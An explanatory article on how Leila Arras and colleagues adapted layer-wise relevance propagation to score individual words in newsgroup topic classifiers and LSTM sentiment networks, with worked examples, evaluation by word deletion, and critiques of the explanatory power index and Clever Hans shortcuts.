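# Word-level explanations of text classifiers and recurrent networks by Leila Arras and colleagues

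## How a model's decision is traced back to its inputs

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as newsgroup posts by topic or film reviews by how favourable they are. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and return a label without explaining it. Between 2016 and 2019, Leila Arras and colleagues in Berlin developed a way to show which words led a network to its decision, for example to file a message under medicine. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that three of them had helped to invent for images, to work on text. It gives each word a number, which is positive if the word counted toward the class and negative if it counted against it.

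Accuracy figures cannot replace this kind of answer, because a model can be right for a bad reason. In the best-known case, *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with twenty kinds of object to recognise. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses the statistics of small image patches and feeds the result to a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. But when LRP was applied to a horse picture, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's relevance lay on a copyright tag in the bottom-left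 corner. Averaging over many horse pictures showed relevance concentrated in the same corner.

The photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried such a tag, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The test pictures had the tags too, so the test score did not reveal the problem. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, report that about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. When they cut it out, the model's support for "horse" weakened significantly, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from car to horse. They also found that on other pictures the model relied on horse and rider, or on hurdles and other surroundings of riding, so the popular story that it recognized horses only by the tag is too simple.

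The text work came from the same circle of Berlin researchers. The 2016 and 2017 papers list Arras and Wojciech Samek at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and their co-authors at Technische Universität Berlin. The papers also list Korea University and, from 2017 on, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The 2016 paper acknowledges funding from the German research ministry, through the Berlin Big Data Center, and from a Korean programme. BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, did not exist yet. BIFOLD now dates its origin to 2019, when the Berlin Big Data Center merged with the Berlin Center for Machine Learning, but its 2022 press release, *Multi-Million funding for AI research "Made In Berlin"*, gives 2020. BIFOLD says the official announcement came on 15 January 2020, which may explain the two dates. Arras is a doctoral researcher and research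 associate at HHI and a member of the BIFOLD Graduate School, according to her BIFOLD staff profile, *Leila Arras*. Among her co-authors, Klaus-Robert Müller is co-director of BIFOLD and Samek is a fellow, according to BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*.

### From a text to one score per word

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A further step usually turns the scores into probabilities. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) start from the raw scores instead, so that they can explain one class in isolation, because each probability depends on the scores of all the classes.

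The target class is the class whose score Arras and colleagues explain, which need not be the class the model chose. One can ask why a message scored high for medicine, or what lowered its score for space travel. The word "orbit" might well have negative relevance for medicine and positive relevance for space travel, so interpreting a word's relevance requires knowing the target class.

Networks compute with numbers, so each word must be represented as a list of numbers, called a word embedding. Arras and colleagues used ready-made word2vec embeddings, with 300 numbers per word. The word2vec algorithm learns embeddings from running text by predicting a word from the average of its neighbours' embeddings, then adjusting the embeddings to improve the prediction. As a result, words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings.

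A text of 100 words thus reaches the network as 30,000 numbers, and LRP yields a relevance for every one of them. A single position in an embedding has no plain meaning to a reader. The researchers therefore add up the relevances that belong to the same word:

Rₜ = R₁,ₜ + R₂,ₜ + … + R_D,ₜ

Here t is the word's position in the text and D is the length of the embedding. If a word's embedding had only three numbers, with relevances 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the word's score would be their sum, 0.4. The sum can hide large positive and negative relevances within a word, because they may cancel. Colouring positive word scores red and negative ones blue turns the text into a heatmap.

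### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation for image classifiers in July 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method works backward through a trained network and requires no retraining.

In the forward pass, a neuron j receives values xᵢ from the neurons in the layer below and multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ to get the contributions zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. It adds these contributions and a constant bⱼ, the bias, to get the total zⱼ. It then applies an activation function to the total, for example one that replaces negative totals with zero.

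The backward pass begins at the output layer, where the neuron for the target class gets a relevance equal to its score and the other neurons get zero. Each neuron's relevance then passes down to the neurons that fed it, in portions that Bach and colleagues call messages. The relevance of a neuron in the lower layer is the sum of the messages it receives from the neurons above. The procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the input.

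The main constraint on the messages is conservation, which means that the messages leaving a neuron must add up to that neuron's relevance. The relevances in each layer therefore add up to the output score. In a text classifier, the word scores also add up to the output score, so each word score is a share of it.

How large should each message be? The natural choice is proportional: an input that supplied 30% of the total gets 30% of the relevance. That goes wrong when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the total in the denominator is then close to zero and the messages can grow without limit. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small positive number ε, the stabilizer, which pushes the denominator away from zero. This is the epsilon rule:

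Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Rᵢ←ⱼ is the message from neuron j down to neuron i, and sign(zⱼ) is +1 if zⱼ is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The activation function does not appear in the rule, so the rule needs no derivatives and works even where the function has none.

Take the smallest possible model, with two inputs and no bias:

f = 1.5·x₁ − 1·x₂

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the contributions are 3 and −1, so the score is 2. Ignoring ε, x₁ gets 3/2 of the score, which is 3, and x₂ gets −1/2 of it, which is −1. These relevances add up to 2, the same as the score. The relevance of x₁ is larger than the score because x₂ lowers the score by 1.

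Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are themselves neurons in a middle layer, fed by two inputs a and b. Say a contributed 3 to x₁ and b contributed −1, while each contributed 0.5 to x₂. The relevance of x₁ then splits into 4.5 for a and −1.5 for b, and the relevance of x₂ splits into −0.5 for each. Adding these shares gives 4 for a and −2 for b, and the total is still 2. Input b counts against the class both because it lowered a neuron that favoured the class and because it raised one that counted against it.

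Conservation alone does not determine these numbers. Bach and colleagues showed this with a deliberately poor rule that divides the score according to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. In the two-input model, that rule gives 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. These also add up to 2, but x₂ appears to favour the class even though it lowered the score. LRP in its general form is a set of constraints that many rules satisfy, so the choice of rule needs further justification.

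Conservation is also only approximate in the original version of the epsilon rule. The bias contributes to the total, so part of the relevance goes to it and never reaches the inputs. The stabilizer absorbs some as well, about half a percent of the score in the example, where ε = 0.01. The loss is much larger where the total is small. If a neuron with relevance 1 had contributions of 3 and −2.99, the messages would be 300 and −299 without a stabilizer. With ε = 0.01, they would be 150 and −149.5, and half of the neuron's relevance would be lost.

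The text papers differ in how they treat the relevance that would go to a neuron's bias and stabilizer. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) divides the bias and stabilizer equally among the neuron's inputs, which restores exact conservation. For LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) leaves part of the relevance with the biases by default and adds a separate rule for gates, where two values are multiplied together. Exact conservation does not obviously make explanations better. In the Fisher vector study, Bach and colleagues got their best heatmaps with ε = 100, a setting that violates it.

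### What sensitivity analysis measures instead

Arras and colleagues compared LRP with an older approach, sensitivity analysis, which scores each input by the squared derivative of the output, (∂f/∂xᵢ)². This score measures how strongly the output would change if that input changed slightly. In the two-input model the derivatives are 1.5 and −1, so the scores are 2.25 and 1.

| | Value | Weight | LRP | Sensitivity analysis |
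|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| x₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | 3.25 |

Squaring removes the sign, so the last column doesn't show that x₂ lowered the score. The sum of 3.25 is the squared length of the gradient (the list of derivatives) and has no direct relation to the score of 2. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar linear model to show another difference, which is that the sensitivity scores contain only the weights. If x₂ is set to zero, so that whatever it stands for is absent, its LRP relevance becomes zero, but its sensitivity score is still 1.

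Arras and colleagues use a picture of a car to distinguish the two methods. Sensitivity analysis is used to find "what makes this car image more or less a car?" and LRP to find out "what makes this image a car at all?" Samek and colleagues compare them on a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis gave high scores to stretches of empty street, which is odd as an explanation of the label but correct as a measure of sensitivity, since placing a motorbike-like shape there would raise the classifier's score. LRP marked the parts of the picture that looked like a scooter.

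The question LRP addresses is more relevant to someone who wants to know why a text got its label, but that does not prove that LRP answers it well. In a linear model, each input's contribution can be read off directly. A deep network provides no such list to check LRP's results against, and a heatmap that looks sensible to a person may still misrepresent what the network did.

### The word-deletion test

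To test word scores without relying on anyone's impression of a heatmap, Arras and colleagues adapted a method from image research, where researchers overwrite the highest-scoring pixels and observe how the prediction changes. If a word mattered to the model, removing it should change the output. They scored all the words of a text once, with the text intact, then deleted them one at a time in order of score. After each deletion they classified the remaining text, and they recorded the accuracy over a large set of texts. They deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero, which kept the other words in place.

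In 2016, Arras and colleagues ran the deletion test in two ways, both with the true class as the target class. In the first, they deleted the highest-scoring words first from texts that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy should then fall, and a steep fall means that the deleted words supported the right answer. In the second, they used misclassified texts and deleted the lowest-scoring words first, which for LRP are the most negative ones. Accuracy should then rise, and a steep rise means that the deleted words counted against the right answer. In 2017, they added a variant for misclassified texts, with the model's wrong choice as the target class. Deleting the words that most favoured the wrong class should again raise accuracy.

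Deleting any words will probably cause some change, so the researchers also delete words at random and compare the curves. A method that does no better than random deletion has not identified the words that matter to the model. The researchers compare ways of scoring words on the same model, because different models react differently to missing words.

The test also judges a word's importance only by its effect on the model's answer. If deleting a trivial word changes that answer, a high score for the word is correct, even if it looks silly to a reader. The high relevance on the copyright tag in the horse pictures was correct for the same reason.

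## 2016–2017: the words that decide a newsgroup post's topic

Arras and colleagues first applied LRP to text in a 2016 workshop paper, which explained one neural network that sorts forum posts by topic. The longer paper of August 2017, *What is relevant in a text document?*, compared the same network with an older kind of classifier. The two models are almost equally accurate, so you can't tell from their test scores whether they rely on different words.

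### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Both papers use 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups with names such as sci.space, sci.med and rec.motorcycles. The version they use has 11,314 training posts and 7,532 test posts, and the two sets come from different periods. Arras and colleagues removed each post's header, punctuation and numbers, and kept at most the first 400 words.

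Their convolutional neural network has 800 filters. Each filter is a set of weights that the network applies to every pair of neighbouring words in a post. The filter's output is high when the pair resembles something it learned to detect, and the network replaces negative outputs with zero. Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's highest output from anywhere in the post. This leaves 800 numbers for a post of any length, which a final linear layer turns into a score for each of the twenty groups. The network classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly. Versions with one-word and three-word filters reached 79.79% and 79.75%.

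The older classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which ignores word order. It has one input for each of the 70,631 words in the training posts. Each input is the number of times the word occurs in the post, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer training posts (a weighting known as TFIDF). The SVM's accuracy was 80.10%. Arras and colleagues attribute the tie to the groups' vocabularies, which differ enough for a linear model to separate most topics. They also cite earlier work in which convolutional networks outperformed such models only on datasets with millions of documents.

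### Relevance in the network and in the SVM

If a filter outputs 0.2, 1.5 and 0.9 at three places in a post, max-pooling keeps only the 1.5. With a weight of 2 for the target class, the filter adds 3.0 to the class score, and the epsilon rule gives it a relevance of 3.0 (ignoring the bias and the stabilizer). A filter with a negative weight would get negative relevance.

Arras and colleagues then pass the relevance back through max-pooling with a winner-take-all rule, which gives all 3.0 to the second position and nothing to the other two. Within the winning pair of words, the epsilon rule applies again. If the first word added 1.2 to the firing and the second added 0.3, they get 2.4 and 0.6. In the real network, a word's final score is the sum of its shares from all 800 filters and from both of the pairs it belongs to.

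Giving the losing places no relevance is correct in the sense that word groups that win no filter have no influence on the decision of such a network, as Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. But the relevance scores don't show how strongly the losing places fired. If the winning pair in the example were deleted, the third place would take over with its firing of 0.9, and the filter would still add 1.8 to the class score. The score would fall by only 1.2, although the deleted pair had a relevance of 3.0.

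For the SVM, LRP needs only one step:

Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ + b/n

Here wᵢ is the class's weight for word i, xᵢ is the word's TFIDF value, b is the bias and n is the number of different words in the post. With a weight of 2, a value of 0.3, a bias of −0.5 and 100 different words, the relevance is 0.6 − 0.005, or 0.595. Apart from the equal split of the bias, the relevances are the terms the SVM adds up, so there is little room for the explanation to be wrong.

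In *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017) give a reason not to read the weights directly. A word can have a large weight because it identifies a class very clearly, yet occur in so few texts that it is not typical of the class. Multiplying the weight by the word's value in each text and adding up the results over the texts of a class corrects for that.

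### The words behind the decisions

Arras and colleagues compared heatmaps of a sci.space post that both models classified correctly. In the SVM's heatmap for the target class medicine, "the", "is" and "of" had strong relevance, some positive and some negative. "Sickness", "mental" and "distress" were blue, meaning they counted against medicine. The researchers rightly call this a mistake, but it is the SVM's rather than LRP's, because LRP only displays the terms of the SVM's sum. Very common words have weight partly because the rarity factor in their version of TFIDF never falls below one, so even a word found in every post still counts.

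The network's heatmap had fewer coloured words, and most of them related to the topic. In the 2016 paper, Arras and colleagues point out that the word "ride" in the same post had strongly negative relevance for every target class they showed except motorcycles. Sensitivity analysis gave "ride" a weakly positive score for those other classes.

A sparse heatmap is easier to read, but Arras and colleagues note that the sparseness comes largely from max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the word pair on which each filter fires most strongly, and a word in none of these pairs gets almost no relevance, whatever the network has learned. A kept pair may also be uninformative, because each filter has a highest firing even in a post with nothing for it to detect. Jacovi and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies film reviews. They set a threshold for each filter and replaced firings below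 it with zero. This discarded about 44% of the word groups that max-pooling had kept, and performance improved slightly.

The network has one clear advantage over the SVM, which is that it can use words that never occurred in training. The post contains "weightlessness", which appears in none of the training posts. The SVM has no input for that word and ignores it. The network receives the word's word2vec embedding, which resembles the embeddings of words in the training posts, and the word gets relevance for the space topic.

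To see which words mattered across the whole collection, Arras and colleagues fixed a target class, scored every word in the test posts and listed the twenty with the highest scores. The December 2016 preprint has a longer version of the network's lists, where the top words are "spacecraft" (11.0), "orbit" (10.8) and "NASA" (8.6) for space, and "symptoms" (7.3) and "treatments" (6.6) for medicine. Some words on the network's lists do not occur in the training posts.

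The SVM's lists included some words with no evident connection to the topic. Arras and colleagues looked up the counts behind four of them:

| Word | Target class | Rank | Where the word occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | medicine | 20 | 18 times in a single test post |
| pat | space | 7 | In 16 groups of the training data, but 54.1% of its uses are in sci.space |
| henry | space | 13 | 201 times in the training data, 79.1% of them in sci.space |
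| nicho | space | 20 | In nine training posts, all in sci.space |

"She" is a different case from the names. The lists rank words by their highest score in any post, and the SVM's input for a word grows with the number of times it occurs in the post. One post that uses "she" 18 times is enough to put it on the list, so its place there is weak evidence about medical posts in general.

The three names probably belong to people who wrote in the space group. Arras and colleagues removed the headers, but names also appear in a post's signature and in the lines it quotes from earlier messages. *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a linear classifier on four of the twenty groups. With the full posts, "keith" and "caltech" are among the top five words for atheism. "Caltech" comes from the email address of a frequent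 poster, which others quoted when they replied. Once the tutorial strips headers, signatures and quotations, both words drop out of the top five, and accuracy falls.

Even that may not remove every name. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained another SVM, which separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. It relied on words from the headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". When they removed the headers, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters instead. Such names help classify test posts from the same groups but would be useless elsewhere, much like the copyright tag in the horse pictures.

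### Is the network less swayed by word counts?

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network "seems less affected by word count regularities" than the SVM. They base this on the lists for three classes and the heatmaps, and they call the judgement subjective. Each list also includes only the top twenty words, such as "spacecraft" and "orbit", so a name that the network used regularly but with moderate relevance would not appear.

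Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) give a counterexample in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They trained their own convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. In a post from sci.electronics, LRP marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics, but a person who marked the relevant words in the same post did not choose it. The name occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in sci.electronics, and Poerner and colleagues think classifiers probably learn it as a sign of that group.

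The post appears with its header, which contains the name, but Poerner and colleagues trained their network on posts without headers, signatures or quotations. The annotated post came from a separate set. It is therefore unclear how many of the 13 uses the network saw in training. Their network was also less accurate, at 70.5%, and they adjusted its word embeddings during training, while Arras and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

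That last difference might matter a lot. When embeddings are fixed, a first name such as "henry" probably has an embedding close to those of many other first names, so a filter can't easily respond to one and not the rest. A word missing from the word2vec vocabulary enters the network as zeros, like every other missing word, so the network cannot learn to use it as a clue. If this is right, the network of Arras and colleagues avoided relying on names mostly because its embeddings were ready-made, and a convolutional network that adjusts its embeddings in training could learn to use names much as the SVM did. Neither paper tested this. The single case of "Kolstad" is enough to show that not all convolutional networks ignore such clues.

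### What happened when words were deleted

Arras and colleagues ran the word-deletion test on the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, deleting up to 50 words from each. Deleting words in the order given by LRP changed accuracy the most in all three variants of the test and for filters covering one, two or three words. It lowered accuracy on correctly classified posts and raised it on misclassified ones.

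Sensitivity analysis came second on the correctly classified posts, clearly ahead of random deletion. But it did worse than random deletion when the researchers deleted the words with the lowest scores for the true class from misclassified posts. The lowest sensitivity scores are mostly zeros and belong to words that have no influence on the network, whereas random deletion sometimes removes an influential word.

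A method whose scores are never negative could hardly have done best in that variant. The two methods agree more than the curves suggest. In 1,165 posts from the space, medicine and graphics groups, they picked the same top word for the network 81.9% of the time. They agreed on the top two words in 42.6% of the posts and on the top four in only 4.0%. Their lists of top words for each class looked equally sensible.

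Gradient × Input would have been a stronger baseline. It multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, which gives signed scores. Poerner and colleagues note that the epsilon rule gives the same result as Gradient × Input when ε is close to zero and the network's only activation function is the one that replaces negative totals with zero. The two methods performed almost identically on their own convolutional network. The deletion curves are therefore good evidence that signed scores find the words that matter to Arras and colleagues' network better than squared derivatives do, but not that LRP is needed to get such scores.

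Deleting the most relevant words lowered the accuracy of the networks with two-word and three-word filters more than that of the network with one-word filters. Arras and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the longer filters respond to phrases as well as single words. The rise in accuracy on misclassified posts is not an improvement usable in practice, because the researchers had to know which posts the network had got wrong.

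### The explanatory power index

The deletion test cannot compare the network with the SVM, so Arras and colleagues proposed the explanatory power index, which uses only the word scores. By this measure, one model is more explainable than another if its word scores are more useful for a further task, in this case classifying the posts again.

The first step is to condense each test post into a list of numbers, the document summary vector. For the network, this is the sum of the embeddings of the post's words, weighted by their relevance to the class the network predicted. The weights can be either one score for the whole word or a separate relevance for each number in its embedding. If a word's embedding is 2 and 1, with relevances 0.5 and −0.2, the relevances add up to a whole-word score of 0.3, and multiplying the embedding by it gives 0.6 and 0.3. The element-wise version multiplies each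 number by its own relevance and gives 1.0 and −0.2. It keeps only the parts of an embedding that mattered for the class, which the researchers expect to help with words that have several meanings. For the SVM, the summary vector is the list of word relevances, with a zero for every vocabulary word that the post does not contain.

The researchers then scale all the vectors to the same length and split them at random into two halves. They classify each post in one half by a vote among the true labels of the K posts in the other half with the closest vectors. They repeat this for ten random splits, average the accuracy for each value of K, and report the best average as the index. For comparison, they also build vectors using sensitivity scores, TFIDF weights, or equal weights for all words.

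| Weights in the summary vector | Network (two-word filters) | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, element-wise | 0.8076 | |
| Sensitivity analysis, element-wise | 0.7993 | |
| LRP, whole words | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| Sensitivity analysis, whole words | 0.7767 | 0.7837 |
| TFIDF | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
| Equal weights | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |

The SVM has one input per word, so the element-wise version does not apply to it. Arras and colleagues conclude from these figures that the network has more explanatory power than the SVM. The lead is about one percentage point, 0.8076 against 0.7978, and is significant only at the 0.10 level, which is weaker than the usual 0.05. It also depends on the element-wise weighting. With whole-word scores, the kind shown in a heatmap, the network gets 0.7847, less than the SVM. The network does have an advantage in size, since its summary vectors have 300 numbers and the SVM's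 have 70,631.

A more basic problem is that the summary vectors may carry the model's prediction, because they use the predicted class as the target class. The index and the accuracy are close to 0.80 for both models. A useless explanation could ignore the words and consist of twenty numbers, with a one for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. The nearest neighbours of a post would then be other posts with the same prediction, most of which really belong to that class. The vote would usually return the model's own prediction, and the index would again be about 0.80.

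Arras and colleagues describe the vectors as unsupervised because a post's true label is not used to make its vector. The model's predicted label is used, however. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that an explanation made for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is, because it can omit evidence for other classes. In their example, a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%. If software highlights only the passages in the notes that support this prediction, a busy clinician will miss the evidence against it. They did not examine the explanatory power index, but LRP with the predicted class as its target fits their description.

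The same problem affects the comparison with TFIDF. The relevances come from a model trained on 11,314 labelled posts, while the TFIDF weights use no labels, so a large gap between them would be expected even if the relevances conveyed little beyond the prediction. Arras and colleagues do not report how the neighbours of the roughly 1,500 misclassified test posts voted, which could have shown how much the index depends on the prediction. If those neighbours mostly voted for the network's wrong answer, the index would largely be a second measurement of accuracy, but frequent votes for the true class would show that the word scores contain something more. Arras and colleagues also did not ask any readers to use the explanations, so their suggestion that the network is "more comprehensible for humans" rests on the index and on their own reading of the heatmaps and word lists.

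## 2017–2019: the words that decide sentiment in an LSTM

The convolutional network in the newsgroup papers processes pairs of neighbouring words, so it can't easily connect a "not" with a "funny" four words later. This limitation matters a lot for film reviews, though hardly at all for sorting posts by topic. In June 2017, Arras and colleagues extended LRP to the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier words as it processes a text. They tested it on an LSTM that rates sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

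### The memory and its gates

An LSTM's memory is a list of numbers, called cells. At each word t, the network updates every cell like this:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is the cell's old value and gₜ is the new signal. The network computes the signal from the current word's embedding and its own output at the previous word, then uses the function tanh to squeeze the result to between −1 and 1. The other two numbers, fₜ and iₜ, are gates. They lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from the same inputs as the signal, but with different weights. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old value stays, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new signal enters. A third gate, the output gate oₜ, sets how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network:

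hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

After the last word, a linear layer turns the outputs h into one score per class.

Say a cell holds 2, the forget gate is 0.5, the new signal is −0.5 and the input gate is 0.8. The old value contributes 1.0 and the new signal contributes −0.4, so the cell's new value is 0.6.

LRP has to pass relevance back through this step. For the addition, the epsilon rule splits relevance in proportion to 1.0 and −0.4. The multiplications are harder because the rule needs parts that add up to a total, and −0.4 is the product of 0.8 and −0.5, not their sum. Setting either factor to zero would make the product zero, so one could argue for giving all the relevance to either one.

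### All the relevance goes to the signal

Arras and colleagues settled this with the signal-take-all rule:

R_gate = 0 and R_signal = R_product

They reason that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, when it determined how much of the signal got through. If the cell's new value of 0.6 has a relevance of 0.6, the old memory gets 1.0, the new signal gets −0.4 and the gates get nothing. With an input gate of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the signal would have contributed only −0.05 and received a correspondingly smaller share of the relevance, so the gate still affects the explanation.

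The 1.0 moves back to the previous word's step, where the procedure repeats. The −0.4 passes through tanh unchanged, and the epsilon rule divides it between the current word's embedding and the network's previous output. The previous output's share also moves back to earlier words.

Two years later, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) added a mathematical argument for the rule. Its co-authors include Sepp Hochreiter, who introduced the LSTM with Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. The argument uses deep Taylor decomposition, which derives LRP rules by approximating each step of a network with a linear function. One first picks a root point, an input at which the function is zero. The function's value at the actual input is then roughly a sum with one term per input variable, and each term is the slope at the root point times the distance from it. These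 terms are the relevances.

For a gated product, the function is

R(z_g, z_s) = sigm(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · c

where z_g and z_s are the totals inside the gate and the signal before the activation functions, sigm is the function that squeezes the gate to between 0 and 1, and c is a constant. A gate of this kind never quite reaches zero, so the product is zero only if z_s is zero. The nearest root point therefore has the same z_g as the actual input. The distance for the gate is zero, so its relevance is zero too, and only the signal's term is left.

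That term doesn't quite equal the relevance being redistributed. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the term grows in proportion to z_s, while the product grows only with tanh(z_s). In the example, the signal of −0.5 comes from a total of about −0.55, which makes the term 10% too large. The error grows for totals further from zero, because tanh flattens out near −1 or 1. A total of −2 gives a signal of −0.96, which makes the term more than twice as large as it should be. Arras and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and note that it would vanish if the LSTM had no tanh at this point. For ordinary LSTMs, the derivation justifies the choice of which neurons receive relevance better than it justifies the amounts.

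*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which introduced the method, leaves the choice of root point open. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) showed that if the root point may depend on the input, the theory can justify any explanation. The root point in the LSTM argument does depend on the input, because it has the same z_g. This seems to matter little for this single product, since every possible root point has a z_s of zero, which makes the gate's term zero whichever one is chosen. But the argument also assumes that c stays constant, which is only an approximation. Sixt and Landgraf also found that the theory is hard to extend to smooth activation functions such as tanh.

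The signal-take-all rule, which gives gates no relevance, also fails in a practical case. Arras and colleagues trained a modified LSTM to predict the final reward in a small game where an agent collects coins, which count only after the agent has picked up a money bag. The rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to the money bag, because the network had used the money bag to open the input gate for later coins. Rules that let some relevance through the gates did assign relevance to the money bag. This LSTM differed from the standard design (its signal was never negative, for instance), so the result doesn't carry over directly to sentiment networks. Still, a word like "not" could plausibly work in the same way, by changing what the network does with the next word.

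### Early words and the forget gate

On the way back through the memory, relevance shrinks at every step by the value of the forget gate. If the gate is always 0.9, a signal from 20 steps before the end gets 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of what an equally strong signal at the last step gets. At 0.99 it would get 82%, and at 0.5 practically nothing. (This calculation, like the one in the 2019 chapter, leaves out the relevance that travels back through the network's previous outputs.)

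If early words get little relevance by this route, it is because the same gates shrank their signals in the forward pass and left little of them in the memory at the end, not because of a bias in LRP.

### Film reviews

Arras and colleagues used a sentiment network already trained by Jiwei Li and colleagues, who had published it in 2016 along with an analysis based on derivatives. The network is bidirectional, with one LSTM reading the sentence forward and another backward. The final linear layer uses the outputs of both. Each word has an embedding of 60 numbers. The repository *lrp for lstm* contains the trained network, the test sentences and the LRP code.

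The sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels for whole sentences and the phrases within them. On the 2,210 test sentences, the network chose the correct one of five classes 46.3% of the time. It was 82.9% accurate at classifying the non-neutral sentences as positive or negative.

In the heatmaps for very negative sentences, LRP gave "waste", "horrible", "disaster" and "repetitive" positive relevance, and it gave "romantic", "thrilling" and "suspenseful" negative relevance. Sensitivity analysis gave "thrilling" a fairly high score, but the score was unsigned, so it did not show that the word counted against the class.

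The researchers then scored every word in the test sentences with "very positive" as the target class, and listed the ten highest and ten lowest:

| Method | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | funnier, charm, polished, gorgeous, excellent, screen, honest, wall, confidence, perfectly | wrong, n't, forgettable, shame, little, predictable, overblown, trying, lacking, nonsense |
| Sensitivity analysis | broken-down, wall, execution, lackadaisical, milestone, unreality, soldier, mournfully, insight, disorienting | into, what, that, a, do, of, all, ca, in, 's |

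Most of the words in the LRP row make sense. Sensitivity analysis often ranks strong words highest, but these include "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", which are not words of praise. It gives its lowest scores to words with little meaning of their own.

"Screen" and "wall" are odd entries in the LRP list. Arras and colleagues describe the top LRP words as expressing positive sentiment and do not discuss these two. Like "she" in the newsgroup lists, either word may be there because of a single text. "Wall" also ranks second under sensitivity analysis. Since two different methods rank it highly, its position probably reflects the network rather than a flaw in LRP.

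The word-deletion test removed up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences that had at least ten words. The network had classified 835 of these sentences correctly and 1,014 incorrectly. Deleting words in the order given by LRP lowered accuracy fastest on the correctly classified sentences and raised it fastest on the misclassified ones. Sensitivity analysis again did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences, for the same reason as with the newsgroup posts. A version of LRP with exact conservation did slightly worse than the standard version. As in the newsgroup test, none of the methods compared with LRP had signed scores.

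Arras and colleagues also measured where in a sentence the relevance falls. They took the 1,104 sentences with at least 19 words, divided each into ten equal parts and added up the absolute values of the word scores in each part. For every target class except neutral, most of the relevance was in the second half. They suggest this may be because longer review sentences often begin by describing the film and end with the verdict.

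The forget gates probably don't explain the lopsided pattern on their own. They favour late words in the forward LSTM and early words in the backward one, so the two effects should roughly cancel. This is roughly what happened for the neutral class, where relevance was concentrated at both ends of the sentence. The lopsided pattern for the other classes therefore seems to reflect something about the reviews, or about what the network learned from them. Relevance was also spread more smoothly in the forward LSTM than in the backward one. This difference surprised the researchers, because the design treats both directions the same, and it remains unexplained.

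### Negation

In the 2017 heatmaps, the relevance of "not" and "n't" depended on what followed them. With "very negative" as the target class, they had positive relevance before favourable words such as "funny", "good" or "worth", and negative relevance before unfavourable ones such as "horrible" or "waste". A fixed list of good and bad words could not reproduce this dependence on context.

This doesn't mean the network understood the sentences. In "it's not horrible, just horribly mediocre", "not" reasonably counts against "very negative". But "n't" also had negative relevance in "don't waste your money", where the "don't" is what makes the sentence damning. The network seems to have learned that a negation softens a bad word, and to have applied this where it doesn't fit. It still classified the sentence correctly.

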